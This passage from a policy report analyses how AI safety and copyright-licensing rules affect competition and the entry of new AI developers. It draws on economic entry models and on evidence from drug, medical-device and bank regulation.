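Training a model with 10²⁶ operations is already a large investment. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour, the run takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs $139 million. A run at the EU threshold would cost a tenth of that. DeepSeek's V3, the cheap model that caught up with GPT-4, fell below both thresholds. It used roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, estimated from the size of the model and its training data.

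In California and New York, a start-up that spends $139 million on a training run but has little revenue would only have to publish the short report and report incidents. In the EU, it would have the same safety duties as Google. Officials can be lenient with smaller companies, but the EU threshold itself does not exempt a developer that has a powerful model and no sales.

Fixed thresholds also cover more companies over time. If computing becomes five times cheaper, a model at the American threshold will cost $28 million, which many more newcomers could afford. The FRONTIER Act would let a federal official raise its thresholds as computing gets cheaper.

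*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that training computation is the wrong measure. It cites OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many larger ones at coding and almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Newer models gain much of their ability from reinforcement learning after the main training run and from extra computation while they answer a question, which the thresholds do not count. Lawmakers also have to decide whether "training" includes the operations used when one model writes practice problems for the next, or when a developer restarts a run that failed halfway. Companies therefore have a reason to stay just below the threshold and some room to do so. If regulators respond by inspecting training records, compliance costs rise with no gain in safety.

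Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies by their annual spending on AI research or computing. A company that has raised several billion dollars but sells nothing avoids the heavier duties in California and New York, and would avoid them under the FRONTIER Act too, because all three apply those duties only above a minimum revenue. A test based only on spending would cover such a company but still exempt DeepSeek-style developers with small budgets.

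### The jump at the threshold

A threshold exempts companies below it and creates a sudden cost for those that cross it. Suppose the threshold is $500 million in revenue, the duties on large developers cost $10 million a year in total, and a company makes 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales. After crossing the threshold, the company needs another $50 million of sales to earn back the cost, so with revenue between $500 million and $550 million it would make less profit than if it had stayed just below the threshold.

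Few AI developers would stay in that range for long. A company whose revenue triples every year gets from $500 million to $550 million in about a month. The American thresholds are also based on the previous calendar year's revenue, so a company has some warning before the duties begin. The jump is a bigger problem for a developer that grows slowly or is bought by a large company. New York's law combines the revenue of companies under common control, so a start-up loses its exemption if Microsoft takes control of it, but not if Microsoft takes only a minority stake.

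Adding tiers makes the increase in duties at each threshold smaller. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have made every large developer hire a licensed auditor to review its safety every six months, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Under the July bill, developers with revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending in three years would need a yearly compliance audit. Only those with revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending would need continuous assessment by an auditor. The change removed the most intrusive duty from companies trying to catch up with the leaders.

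### Companies that build on other models

New York's law does not cover most AI start-ups, because they build products on Claude, GPT or an open-weight model and never train a frontier model themselves. Its definition of a frontier developer also seems to exclude a company that modifies someone else's large model, since the company must itself have used enough computation to pass the threshold. The EU sets a lower threshold for modifications. Under guidelines the Commission issued in 2025, a company that uses more than a third of a model's original training computation to modify it generally takes on a developer's duties for the modification.

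Covered developers can still pass their costs on to customers, but the effect on frontier prices should be tiny. A $50 million compliance bill, spread over Anthropic's sales at its third-quarter rate, would add less than a tenth of 1% to its prices. Contract terms could matter more if a developer protects itself by barring certain uses or demanding records from its customers.

Laws that regulate the uses of AI are likely to cost these companies more than laws that regulate models. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that laws on uses can burden model developers too, because customers who face compliance costs buy less AI. The Commission's estimate of €9,000 to €14,500 per high-risk system and Mueller's €400,000 are both estimates for laws on uses. A legislature that exempts small model developers but regulates every hiring tool could harm start-ups more than SB 53 does.

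### Different rules in different states

A developer that offers its model online will usually have to meet every state's rules. Some differences between those rules add little cost. California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York allows 72 hours, so a developer that reports within 72 hours meets both deadlines. New York may also accept reports made under an equivalent federal standard, if one is ever adopted.

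Other differences between the state laws add work. New York and Illinois each want large developers to file ownership information, and Illinois also wants the audit. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that states with the same compute threshold might count operations differently, so that a model is covered in one state and exempt in another. A company would then need lawyers in each state just to learn whether the law applied to it. This fixed cost would fall on developers near the threshold, and not on Google, whose models exceed it under any counting method.

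### Compliance costs by company size

Some evidence contradicts the usual assumption that regulation weighs most on the smallest companies. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) measured the cost through wages. It used descriptions of each occupation's tasks to estimate how much of the work consists of complying with government rules, and combined these estimates with records of the jobs at individual American workplaces from 2002 to 2014. Compliance took an average of 1.34% of a firm's wage bill. The share rose with size, peaked at workplaces with around 500 employees, and fell among the largest.

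Exemptions and lighter enforcement for small firms could produce this pattern, while the largest firms spread their fixed costs over more staff. The AI laws have a similar design. If they work the same way, they would put the most pressure on a mid-sized developer that has lost its exemption but doesn't yet have Google's revenue.

The comparison is loose. Wages don't include auditors' fees or sales lost to delay, and a frontier developer spends far more on computing than most American employers do. The study also covers only existing firms, so it would miss founders deterred by the rules. Still, it gives a reason to look for damage among mid-sized developers as well as start-ups.

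## Economic models: how fees and fixed costs change the number of firms

Some licence fees and compliance costs grow with a developer's sales, and others are the same for every developer. Economists have a standard model, simple enough to solve by hand, of how each kind changes the number of firms a market can support.

### How many firms can cover their costs

Suppose identical firms sell the same product at a price of a − Q, where Q is the total they sell and a is the price at which nobody buys. Each unit costs c to produce. Each firm also pays a fixed cost F, such as the cost of training a model. A firm that sells q units makes a profit of

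(a − Q − c) × q − F

If the firm sells one more unit, it gains the margin a − Q − c, but the price drops slightly on the q units it was already selling. It stops expanding when the gain equals the loss, at q = a − Q − c. With n identical firms, Q = nq, which gives q = (a − c)/(n + 1). The margin equals q, so each firm earns ((a − c)/(n + 1))² before it pays F. New firms enter until those earnings only just cover F:

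((a − c)/(n + 1))² = F, so n = (a − c)/√F − 1

If a − c is 12 and F is 4, the market supports 12/2 − 1 = 5 firms. A flat licence fee of 5 raises F to 9 and leaves 12/3 − 1 = 3 firms. If copyright owners instead charge a royalty of 2 per unit, a − c falls to 10, F stays at 4, and the market supports 10/2 − 1 = 4 firms.

| Rule | Firms | HHI | Price | Units sold | Paid to owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
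| None | 5 | 2,000 | c + 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Flat fee of 5 per firm | 3 | 3,333 | c + 3 | 9 | 15 |
| Royalty of 2 per unit | 4 | 2,500 | c + 4 | 8 | 16 |

The flat fee and the royalty raise almost the same amount for the owners. The flat fee drives out more firms, but buyers pay more under the royalty because it adds to the cost of every unit. A legislature could therefore reasonably choose the royalty to keep more developers in the market or the flat fee to keep AI cheap.

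Because of the square root, fixed costs have to rise a lot before many firms leave. The five licences priced earlier would add 0.44% to OpenAI's 2025 costs. If every firm's fixed cost in the example rose by that much, n would fall from 5 to 4.99. A complete set of licences costing a hundred times as much would add 44%, and the market would then support four firms. If demand grew so that twice as many people wanted the product at every price, each firm would earn twice as much, which would offset a doubling of F.

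Real markets also contain whole numbers of firms. If F is 3, the formula gives 5.9, so five firms operate and each makes a profit of 1. A new fee of less than 1 would drive none of them out. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) uses a different model and similarly finds that a fixed cost common to all suppliers changes competition only if it is large enough to change which of them take part.

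### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that firms choose how much to sell and let the market set the price. If they sold identical products and undercut each other instead, two firms would push the price down to the marginal cost c, neither could pay for training, and only one would survive. If customers have strong preferences between Claude and ChatGPT, the market can support more firms than the formula predicts.

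The model also takes the fixed cost F as given, but frontier developers choose how much to spend on training and tend to spend more as the market grows. A larger market may therefore lead to larger AI models rather than more firms. The model leaves out both investors who keep a company going for years at a loss, as OpenAI's have, and open-weight developers that earn nothing directly from their models.

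Counting firms also leaves out competitors that have not entered the market yet. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes a developer whose customers build products on its model and get better terms if they can switch to an open-weight model or a newcomer. A newcomer will make them an offer if the fee covers its costs of answering queries and collecting data. A licensing rule that raises the cost of data could therefore weaken customers' bargaining position even if no firm enters or leaves.

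Assuming that firms are identical is the most important simplification for this question, because a rule can widen the existing differences between a newcomer and Google.

### How a rule can favour incumbents

Incumbents may have trained their models before the rule applied. Suppose three developers are already in the market and a licensing law raises F from 4 to 9 for newcomers only. A fourth firm would earn (12/5)² = 5.76 before fixed costs, enough to cover an F of 4 but not 9, so it stays out and each incumbent keeps a profit of 5. Without the law, two more firms would have entered and reduced that profit to zero.

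This advantage fades as training data go out of date. *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025) estimates that general training data lose half their value in three to five years. Books keep their value longer. Google has spent hundreds of millions of dollars scanning 40 million of them, according to *Worried About AI Monopoly?* (Carrier and Slater, 2025), and it can use the scans for every future model if the law lets it keep them.

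Some incumbents also have permission to train on their users' data. Carrier and Slater note that Google's and Meta's standard terms allow this for posts on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, each of which has more than a billion users. Abbott and Marar (2026) reply in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* that anyone can scrape public posts. That reply is fair as long as copying doesn't require a paid license. Under a licensing rule, a newcomer would need permission from the people who wrote the posts, which Meta already has. The rule would also put OpenAI and Anthropic at a disadvantage to Google and Meta, because neither has a social network of that size.

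Incumbents can also try to buy exclusive licences. In the example with three developers, a fourth would cut each incumbent's earnings from 9 to 5.76, a loss of 3.24. The newcomer would make only 1.76 after fixed costs. If it needs a particular archive to enter, any one incumbent can afford to outbid it.

In an essay for ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, García argues that this is already happening and that exclusive deals are building a "data moat" around the largest companies. Her examples include OpenAI's contracts with Reddit and News Corp. But Reddit also sells to Google, and News Corp to Meta, so neither seller is exclusive to OpenAI. An archive's owner can often earn more by selling to everyone. The worry makes more sense for the subtler terms Peukert lists in another ProMarket essay, such as volume discounts and early access. These can put small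 buyers at a disadvantage even without exclusivity.

García's remedy would apply only to exclusive deals. After about six months, any developer could license the same works at a rate set by law. That rate would be slightly worse for the parties than a normal private deal, so owners would have a reason to sell to several buyers from the start.

An incumbent can gain from a rule that raises its costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs more. Suppose five firms are breaking even with a fixed training cost, F, of 4 each, and a new rule costs three large firms 2 each and two small firms 6 each. The small firms close. Each large firm then earns 9, pays 4 for training and 2 for the rule, and makes a profit of 3.

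The leading AI companies have not behaved as if licensing would help them by raising their rivals' costs. They have spent years in court arguing that training is fair use, and Peukert's study for the European Parliament concludes that AI firms do best in the short run when they pay no royalties. The companies also face large bills for past copying, which gives them another reason to defend fair use. Safety standards are more likely to be a way of raising rivals' costs, since the six companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to help write them.

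### The European Parliament study

The Parliament's legal affairs committee requested the study from Peukert, an economist at the University of Lausanne, and the opinions in it are his own. He compares four regimes: a free exception for AI training, an exception with an opt-out, a market in negotiated licences and a statutory licence.

In his model, the value of AI to users depends on how many existing works developers may use and on whether new works keep arriving:

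value = D × σ^2.88 × μ^0.5

D is the stock of existing works, and σ is the share of it that developers may use. μ is the ratio of the flow of new works to the flow needed to keep the stock up to date, capped at 1. The value of AI falls by 26% if developers lose access to 10% of existing works, and by 11% if creators produce only 80% of the new works needed.

Peukert assumes that creators produce less when AI companies use their work without paying, and that royalties can reverse the drop. He puts the drop at about a fifth, based on uploads to the stock photo site Unsplash after it released images for commercial AI training. He assumes that running a licensing system takes 10% of royalties, the average for 19 European collecting societies. He also assumes strong competition between AI firms, and sets the remaining parameters so that the model reproduces an estimate that AI is worth $97 billion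 a year to American users beyond what they pay.

| Regime | Total yearly benefit | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence | $98.8bn | Developers can use everything, and royalties pay for new works |
| Negotiated licences, equal bargaining power | $84.6bn | Royalties are higher than new works require, which raises prices |
| Free exception | $79.8bn | Nobody pays for new works |
| Exception with opt-out | $73.9bn | Nobody pays for new works, and some existing works disappear |

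In Peukert's model, users bear nearly all of the royalty. His results imply that the best royalty, which he calls "modest", is about half of AI firms' revenue. Overheads are 10% of royalties and come to $243 million, so royalties are $2.43 billion, and the firms keep $2.3 billion. According to his equations, a royalty of that size roughly doubles the price of AI and hardly changes what the firms keep. Users are still better off than under the free exception because the AI models are better. Creators recover the cost of the extra work and almost nothing more, whereas they would gain $32.2 billion under negotiated licences.

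The royalty is such a large share because Peukert matched the model to yearly American AI sales of only about $2.25 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone took in seven times the $2.43 billion royalty bill, so a much smaller percentage could now raise the same sum.

Several changes would reverse his ranking:

- If administration is expensive or competition between AI firms is weak, the best royalty falls toward zero and the free exception wins.
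- If creators respond little to money, or if models hardly need new works, royalties raise prices and achieve little else.
- If owners can license their works cheaply and ask for no more than new works require, negotiated licences do about as well as a statutory one.
- If officials set the rate too low, the flow of new works falls short. Peukert finds that this does more harm than a rate slightly too high, and advises regulators to err upward.

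The study cannot show whether a statutory licence would leave more developers in the market, because its model fixes the strength of competition, so no royalty can drive a firm out. In the free-entry model, a royalty can reduce the number of firms. Suppose answers cost nothing to produce, so that a is 12, and F is 4. A royalty of 51% leaves each firm with 49% of its earnings, and n falls from 5 to 12 × √0.49/2 − 1 = 3.2, which leaves room for three firms. Peukert's advice to err on the high side when setting the royalty is therefore riskier than his model suggests.

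In the ProMarket essay, he argues that statutory licensing would help newcomers because all firms would get equal access and larger firms would pay more. This is persuasive only if the fee rises with revenue. US law already sets statutory rates for some uses of music, and the section on shared inputs covers how that has worked.

### Does copyright protect newcomers or shut them out?

Carrier and Slater argue on the security and law site Lawfare that licensing would let the largest companies "pull up the ladder", because only they can afford to work out who holds the rights. There is no register of who owns what, many owners are hard to trace, and publishing contracts often fail to say whether the author or the publisher controls AI rights.

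The argument is strong for scattered works and weaker for large catalogues. Carrier and Slater complain that a few companies own much of the valuable material, such as Universal's five million songs and Getty's 625 million items. Such concentrated ownership is a reason to worry about the price, but it also lets a start-up license a great deal from one seller.

They also overstate the cost of books when they write that only the largest technology companies could afford to match Google's scanning. Anthropic built its own collection for "tens of millions of dollars", according to court documents that the copyright blog Copyhype (2025) quotes in a reply to their essay. That would be a large expense for a company with a $100 million budget, but it is far less than the cost of training a frontier model.

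Copyhype argues that weak copyright favours large firms. It relies mainly on a passage from the law professor Jonathan Barnett, who argues that if nobody has to pay for data, a company that only produces data cannot raise money, and data production moves into large firms that can fund it from their other businesses. A newcomer then has to build its own supply of data. Copyhype adds that Meta began to seek licences for books but gave up after learning that most of the books were on a pirate site.

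The weak step in Barnett's argument is the claim that free training would leave data unfunded. A fair use ruling would let developers train on works they can lawfully get, but publishers could still put archives behind a paywall and charge for access or for live news. Companies have also kept buying data. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, count about 280 licensing deals by April 2026, when the law was still unsettled. Barnett's argument fits publicly posted works better, because their owners don't control access to them. If photographers stop posting because AI companies use their pictures for free, as the Unsplash evidence suggests some do, companies with their own supply of pictures will gain.

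Copyhype also asks why authors should work for free when engineers and chip makers do not. That is a reasonable point about fairness, but it does not help the argument about competition, because the price of chips is one of the main reasons so few companies build frontier models.

Abbott and Marar, of the free-market Mercatus Center, doubt that the need for data keeps firms out of the market. They cite open collections such as Common Crawl, which holds text from 50 billion web pages, a growing trade in commercial datasets, and the many laboratories that had overtaken the original GPT-4 by late 2024. They add that start-ups such as Anthropic and Mistral raised hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, which could pay for data as well as computing.

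All of these companies entered while they could scrape most of the web without paying. Common Crawl is full of copyrighted pages, so a strict licensing rule would restrict the source that Abbott and Marar offer as proof of easy access. Their evidence shows only that newcomers could get data under loose rules. It supports Carrier and Slater more than Copyhype on whether newcomers could get data under strict rules.

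Abbott and Marar also use a narrower definition of a barrier to entry. They count a cost only if it leaves consumers worse off than they would be under a policy to remove it, and they argue that a market with few firms may already be efficient. The free-entry example supports their point about efficiency. With no licence fee and F at 4, five firms produce a total benefit of 50, all of which goes to buyers. Two firms would produce 56, because the industry would pay for training twice instead of five times. But buyers would get only 32 of that, so the market with five firms is better by Abbott and Marar's own consumer test.

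A duty to negotiate with every owner would probably make it harder for new firms to enter. The case against a duty to pay through a single body is weaker. Technology may reduce the cost of negotiation. Jurcys and Fenwick propose that AI agents bargain for individual creators, but warn that the agents could collude or fail to coordinate.

If licensing costs drove small developers out, the resulting concentration could lower the price the survivors pay for data. Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026), in *Market Design for AI*, model a single AI firm that buys from many creators who all have full rights to refuse. Because it is the only buyer, the firm pays less than would bring out the best work, and it underpays the most original creators the most.

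Dai and colleagues suggest that an intermediary bargain for all the creators and take part of the payment as a lump sum. In a model with one AI firm, a lump sum doesn't harm competition. But if several developers each had to pay it, it would be a fixed cost like any other.

### When safety scrutiny helps newcomers

Safety rules can have the opposite effect to a flat fee if they burden well-known companies more. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models this with an incumbent and a newcomer that each train a simple statistical model. Each company decides how many of its training examples to label with the most useful answer and how many with the safest one. Labeling more examples for safety makes the model less useful. The incumbent has to meet a stricter safety limit because regulators and the public watch it more closely.

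Jagadeesan and colleagues then calculate how much data the newcomer needs to match the incumbent's performance. The amount is finite even if the incumbent has unlimited data, because the safety limit holds back the incumbent's performance however much it collects. When the incumbent has little data, the newcomer needs about as much. As the incumbent's dataset grows, the newcomer's requirement grows more slowly. With a figure from research on language models, the requirement rises with the incumbent's data to the power of 0.75, so a tenfold increase in the incumbent's data raises the requirement only 5.6-fold. Beyond a certain point, the requirement stops growing.

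The newcomer's advantage shrinks quickly if it faces nearly the same safety limit as the incumbent. Let D be the performance gap that their different safety limits would cause if both companies had unlimited data. Halving D multiplies the data the newcomer needs by about 8, and by about 15 once D is small. This gives some support to laws that exempt small developers. It also suggests that extending the full duties to them could harm entry more than the paperwork costs imply.

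The size of the effect in real markets is unknown. The model assumes that safety reduces performance and that every customer picks the better performer. But a bank that wants a reliable AI system may prefer the safer one, which would help the incumbent. The safety plans that California and New York require may also reduce the performance of large developers' systems only slightly. The model treats data as the only input, so the newcomer never has to pay for computing.

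The model also implies that competition and safety can conflict. The newcomer enters the market by selling a less safe product, and Jagadeesan and colleagues warn of a race to the bottom. They do not model how the incumbent would respond, which is a question for the models of racing.

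## Drug regulation: effects of approval rules on entry and firm size

In the free-entry model, a higher fixed cost reduces the number of firms the market can support. Something similar happened in the US drug industry in 1962, when Congress made it much more expensive to bring new drugs to market. Economists use this change to study the effects of approval costs because they can count new drugs, and the companies behind them, before and after a single date.

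### The 1962 amendments

From 1938, a company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before selling it, and it could start selling if the FDA did not object by a deadline. Then thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe, caused severe birth defects. The FDA had kept it off the American market under the 1938 law, but some American doctors had received it for experimental use, and alarm over the drug helped Congress pass the Kefauver-Harris Amendments.

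The amendments required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. Companies also had to submit a plan before testing a drug on people, and the FDA could change or stop the tests. The FDA no longer had a deadline, so a company could not sell a drug until the agency approved it.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted drugs that contained a chemical nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the law, he assumed that companies want a certain number of drugs on the market and introduce new ones to close the gap:

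new drugs per year = a + bX + cP − kN

X measures prescriptions sold, P measures spending on doctors and N is the number of new chemicals already introduced. Peltzman fitted the equation to data from 1948 to 1962 and estimated k at 0.67, meaning companies closed about two-thirds of the gap each year. For the years after 1962, the equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year, roughly 25 more than companies introduced, and Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments. He estimated that the net harm to consumers was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases, not counting any effect on drug safety.

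### Was innovation already slowing?

The number of new drugs had fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. Peltzman's equation accounts for this fall and predicts a recovery that did not happen. But he fitted it to only 15 years of data, and it has no term for research becoming harder.

Five years later, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas listed other possible causes in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. The easy discoveries of the 1950s may have run out. Thalidomide may have made companies and doctors more cautious regardless of the law, and better methods of detecting side effects made testing more expensive. Peltzman's method attributes the effects of all these factors to regulation.

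Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain to separate the effect of American rules from other causes of the decline in new drugs. British companies had access to the same science and also faced the thalidomide scandal. Britain introduced safety reviews in 1963 but did not require proof that a drug worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the British fall shows what would have happened in the United States without the American rules, those rules account for the remaining factor of two. More detailed estimates put that factor between 1.8 and 2.3, or over a third of the total rise in the cost of a new drug.

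The estimate based on British figures is more believable than Peltzman's result, though those figures include only two years before 1962. It may be low, because British companies also developed drugs for American patients and so bore some of the cost of American rules. Approval rules roughly doubled the cost of a new drug, and other causes raised it further.

### Large and small drug companies

*Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (Grabowski and Vernon, 1977) looked at which companies still introduced new prescription ("ethical") drugs.

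| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chemicals introduced as drugs | 233 | 93 | 76 |
| Companies that introduced at least one | 51 | 34 | 23 |
| Four largest companies' share of sales of new drugs | 24.0% | 25.0% | 48.7% |
| Four largest companies' share of all drug sales | 26.5% | 24.0% | 26.1% |

More than half of the companies that had introduced new drugs stopped doing so. The four largest companies' share of new-drug sales doubled, but their share of all drug sales barely changed. Smaller companies could keep selling their existing drugs, but an AI developer that stopped releasing new models would lose its customers much sooner than a drug company would.

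The largest companies could also work around the rules by using their factories and sales staff abroad to earn money from a drug in Europe while the FDA was still reviewing it. Of the 57 American discoveries that went on sale in Britain from 1960 to 1962, only six reached American patients later than British patients or not at all. From 1972 to 1974, 18 of 28 did.

Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, tested whether regulation hurt small companies more than large ones, which the evidence above does not show. He sorted American drug companies by how much they spent on research and used British productivity trends to estimate how each group would have done without the FDA's rules. Small companies suffered "devastating" losses in research productivity. The largest had moderate losses but apparently gained overall, because they faced less competition and sold more. This result is what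 we would expect from the last section's example of a rule that raises rivals' costs.

The comparison with Britain is weaker evidence about small companies than about the industry as a whole. If the easy discoveries had run out and the remaining ones needed large laboratories, small companies would have fallen behind without any new law. The damage to them was also not permanent. Many new drugs now start in small biotechnology companies, which often sell or license them to a large company that can pay for the final trials. Small firms can therefore survive strict approval rules as inventors, even if few bring a product to market alone.

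### Medical devices

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and it sometimes moves one type of device to a lower class while leaving similar types alone. This gives researchers a better comparison than one between two countries in the 1960s.

Class III devices carry the most risk and usually need clinical evidence before sale. Manufacturers of Class II devices usually only have to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Most Class I manufacturers just register with the FDA. In a survey of 204 mostly young companies, FDA-related costs averaged $75 million for a Class III device and $24 million for a Class II device.

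*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compares each of 12 device types that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative with similar types that were not reclassified. The two groups had followed the same trends before the change, and manufacturers found the FDA's decisions hard to predict, so the lighter rules are a plausible cause of later differences between the groups.

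Patents and FDA submissions rose by 140% or more. The number of first-time manufacturers rose by 600%, but from only 0.1 a year for each type, which means from about one new company a year to about eight across all 12 types. Companies with the least experience of FDA delays submitted about 850% more devices, compared with 50% more for the most experienced. The smallest companies also had the largest increase in patents. Rogers' results support Thomas's finding that strict approval burdens small companies most, and they suggest that knowing how to deal with the regulator is an advantage in itself.

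The effects on safety depended on the device. The move from Class III to Class II caused no statistically clear change in serious accidents, although Rogers' preferred estimate shows more hospitalisations. A second, lower-risk set of devices, such as ventilator tubing, moved from Class II to Class I. Reported hospitalisations from these devices fell by 61% to 71%, and the price of procedures using them fell by about a third.

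Rogers thinks safety improved because manufacturers became more exposed to lawsuits. Makers of Class II devices could cite their compliance with FDA rules as a defence in court, and they lost that defence when their devices moved to Class I. The gains were concentrated among large companies, which cannot escape damages through bankruptcy as easily as small ones. When the FDA relaxed the rules for another group of devices in 2015, their makers had no such defence to lose, and safety did not improve.

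These results apply to familiar devices that the FDA had already judged to be fairly safe. Rogers estimates that moving a type of device from Class III to Class II makes accidents more severe until that type has been on the market for about 30 years. For a move from Class II to Class I, he estimates 63 years. His study is therefore weak support for light rules on a technology whose failures are still poorly understood.

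### The first product waits longest

Approval rules can also favour companies that enter after the first. Stern (2017) found in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* that the first high-risk device of its type spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in FDA review than later ones, which implies about 28 months for the first and 21 for the others. The device's technical novelty explained little of the difference. Reviews were shorter once the FDA had published guidelines for a type of device, so part of the delay seems to come from the agency working out what to ask for.

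Fierce Biotech's *Device industry suffers from first-mover disadvantage due to FDA regs* reports that the extra wait for approval costs the first company about $6.7 million, compared with an average of $94 million to bring a high-risk device to market. The delay discourages smaller companies from going first, because many have no income from other products while they wait.

An AI regulator that had to approve models before release would probably also take longer to approve the first model with a new ability. This delay would burden the leading companies more than those behind them, unless a start-up developed the ability first. Clear published tests would shorten the wait for everyone.

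### Fees, waivers and approval of copies

Generic drugs are copies of medicines whose patents have expired. In 2012 their makers agreed to pay the FDA about $300 million a year to fund faster reviews (Berndt, Conti and Murphy, 2018, *The generic drug user fee amendments*). Part of the money came from a yearly fee on each factory, regardless of its sales. If the fee were $200,000, a company with one factory and four drugs would pay $50,000 per drug, while a company with one factory and 200 drugs would pay $1,000 per drug.

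Berndt and colleagues found that in 2017 a large share of the companies with approved generics had fewer than five, while a few companies had hundreds or thousands. The number of factories had fallen by 10% to 11% since 2013. The fees may have contributed to this decline, but production was also moving abroad, and the size of the decline alone doesn't show how much each factor mattered.

Congress changed the fees in 2017. Companies now pay a yearly fee that depends on how many approved generics they own. Those with five or fewer pay 10% of the top rate, and the fee jumps to 40% of that rate when a company wins its sixth approval. The factory fee remains, but a new factory owes nothing until the FDA approves a generic made there.

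*Peltzman Revisited* reports that more companies entered the market and prices fell after the 2017 changes, which also lowered other barriers to making generics. Easier entry for generics discourages some research into new drugs, but the paper estimates that consumers gained more from competition than they lost from reduced research.

The application fee for a new drug is more than $4 million, but Congress allows a company with fewer than 500 employees to have it waived for its first drug. The waiver removes only a small part of the cost, because the company must still pay for the trials.

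Shortened approval removes much more of the burden on entrants. Since 1984, the maker of a generic has had to show that its copy delivers the same active ingredient to the body in the same way, but it has not had to repeat the original trials. The FDA keeps its standards for new drugs. The vast majority of prescriptions in the United States are now for generics.

An AI law could borrow this idea where the product is the same. If a second company hosts an unchanged open-weight model, it could rely on the developer's tests. A distilled model, meaning one trained on another model's outputs, is harder to treat as a copy. It may perform like the original on ordinary questions but lack its safeguards, so a regulator would have reason to test it separately.

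### How far the comparison with AI goes

The cost of testing a drug or an AI model before release depends little on how many people will use it. Peltzman found that after 1962 companies concentrated their new drugs in larger markets, perhaps to spread that cost over more sales. An approval fee for each AI model could likewise lead developers to drop specialised models and those for less common languages.

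If approval of an AI model cost $75 million, the average for a Class III medical device, it would add 54% to the cost of a $139 million training run, the size at the American compute threshold, but 7.5% to the cost of a $1 billion run. No enacted AI safety law requires approval before release. The history of drug regulation is therefore a better guide to a licensing regime for AI than to the reports and safety plans that developers must write today.

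Patents make approval costs easier for drug companies to bear. A new drug usually has years of protection from copies, during which its maker can charge enough to recover the cost of trials. AI developers have no comparable protection from later competitors. A slow approval process might give leading developers some protection, though, if later competitors also had to go through it.

Drug trials take years because researchers must wait to see what happens to patients. Many tests of an AI model take days or weeks, so approval of AI models could be much faster. But a delay that would matter little to a drug company could ruin an AI developer. The extra 7.2 months that Stern measured is longer than the four months by which open-weight models trailed the leaders in May 2026.

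Harm is also easier to measure in medicine. The FDA can compare patients who took a drug with patients who did not, and Rogers could count deaths and hospitalisations before and after a rule changed. No such count exists for the catastrophes that AI safety laws aim to prevent, so a regulator that relaxed its rules might not learn of a mistake until a catastrophe happened. Lawsuits would be a poor substitute for approval, because a small developer could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe and even a large one might go bankrupt. Rogers suggests making small device companies buy liability insurance, so that insurers have a reason to check their safety. Requiring the same of small AI developers would bring back some of the fixed cost that exempting them was meant to remove.

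## Bank regulation: compliance costs, new banks and risk-taking

An American bank needs regulators' approval before it can take insured deposits, and once open it must keep meeting rules on lending, reporting and capital. Congress added many rules in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the financial crisis, and for years afterwards almost nobody opened a bank. Economists have argued for decades about whether banks take fewer risks when they have fewer competitors. Banking therefore offers evidence on both steps of the argument about AI.

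### What compliance costs small banks

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), an association of state regulators, asks small banks each year what they spend on compliance. The St. Louis Fed's *Scale Matters* (2016), by Dahl, Meyer and Neely, used answers from 469 banks with up to $10 billion in assets. It compared each bank's 2014 compliance spending with its noninterest expenses (running costs apart from interest).

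| | Banks with under $100m in assets | Banks with $1bn to $10bn in assets |
|---|---|---|
| Average compliance spending | $163,800 | $1.8m |
| Share of noninterest expenses | 8.7% | 2.9% |
| Compliance staff alone, as a share of noninterest expenses | 5.3% | 1.8% |

The averages imply that the larger banks had about 33 times the running costs of the smallest but spent only 11 times as much on compliance. A purely fixed cost would be the same for both groups, so the burden falls somewhere between a flat fee and a royalty.

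Dahl and his colleagues checked supervisors' confidential ratings of each bank's management and found no sign that larger banks spent less because they complied less well.

CSBS's *Smaller banks have greater compliance burden, according to St. Louis Fed Report* summarises a follow-up with data from 2014 to 2016. The smallest banks spent nearly 10% of their noninterest expenses on compliance, nearly double the share at the largest banks, which spent just over 5%. *Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?* (Siems, 2025) shows that the gap has lasted. It compared the smallest and largest quarters of the banks that answered the survey in each year from 2015 to 2024. The smallest attributed between 11% and 15.5% of their staff costs to compliance, and the largest between 5.6% and 9.6%. The gap was widest in consulting budgets, where compliance took between 49%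 and 64% at the smallest banks and at most 30% at the largest, presumably because a larger bank can employ its own specialists.

All these figures are bankers' own estimates, and bankers who want lighter rules have a reason to guess high. Only about one bank in ten answered the survey that Siems used. Staff time is the largest item and the hardest to measure. Cocheo, in *Reg burden hits small hardest*, quotes the follow-up study's example of a loan officer who splits the day between compliance forms and looking for customers. But if every bank exaggerated by the same proportion, the relative gap between small and large banks would stay the same, so that gap is more believable than the amounts.

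### Why people stopped opening banks

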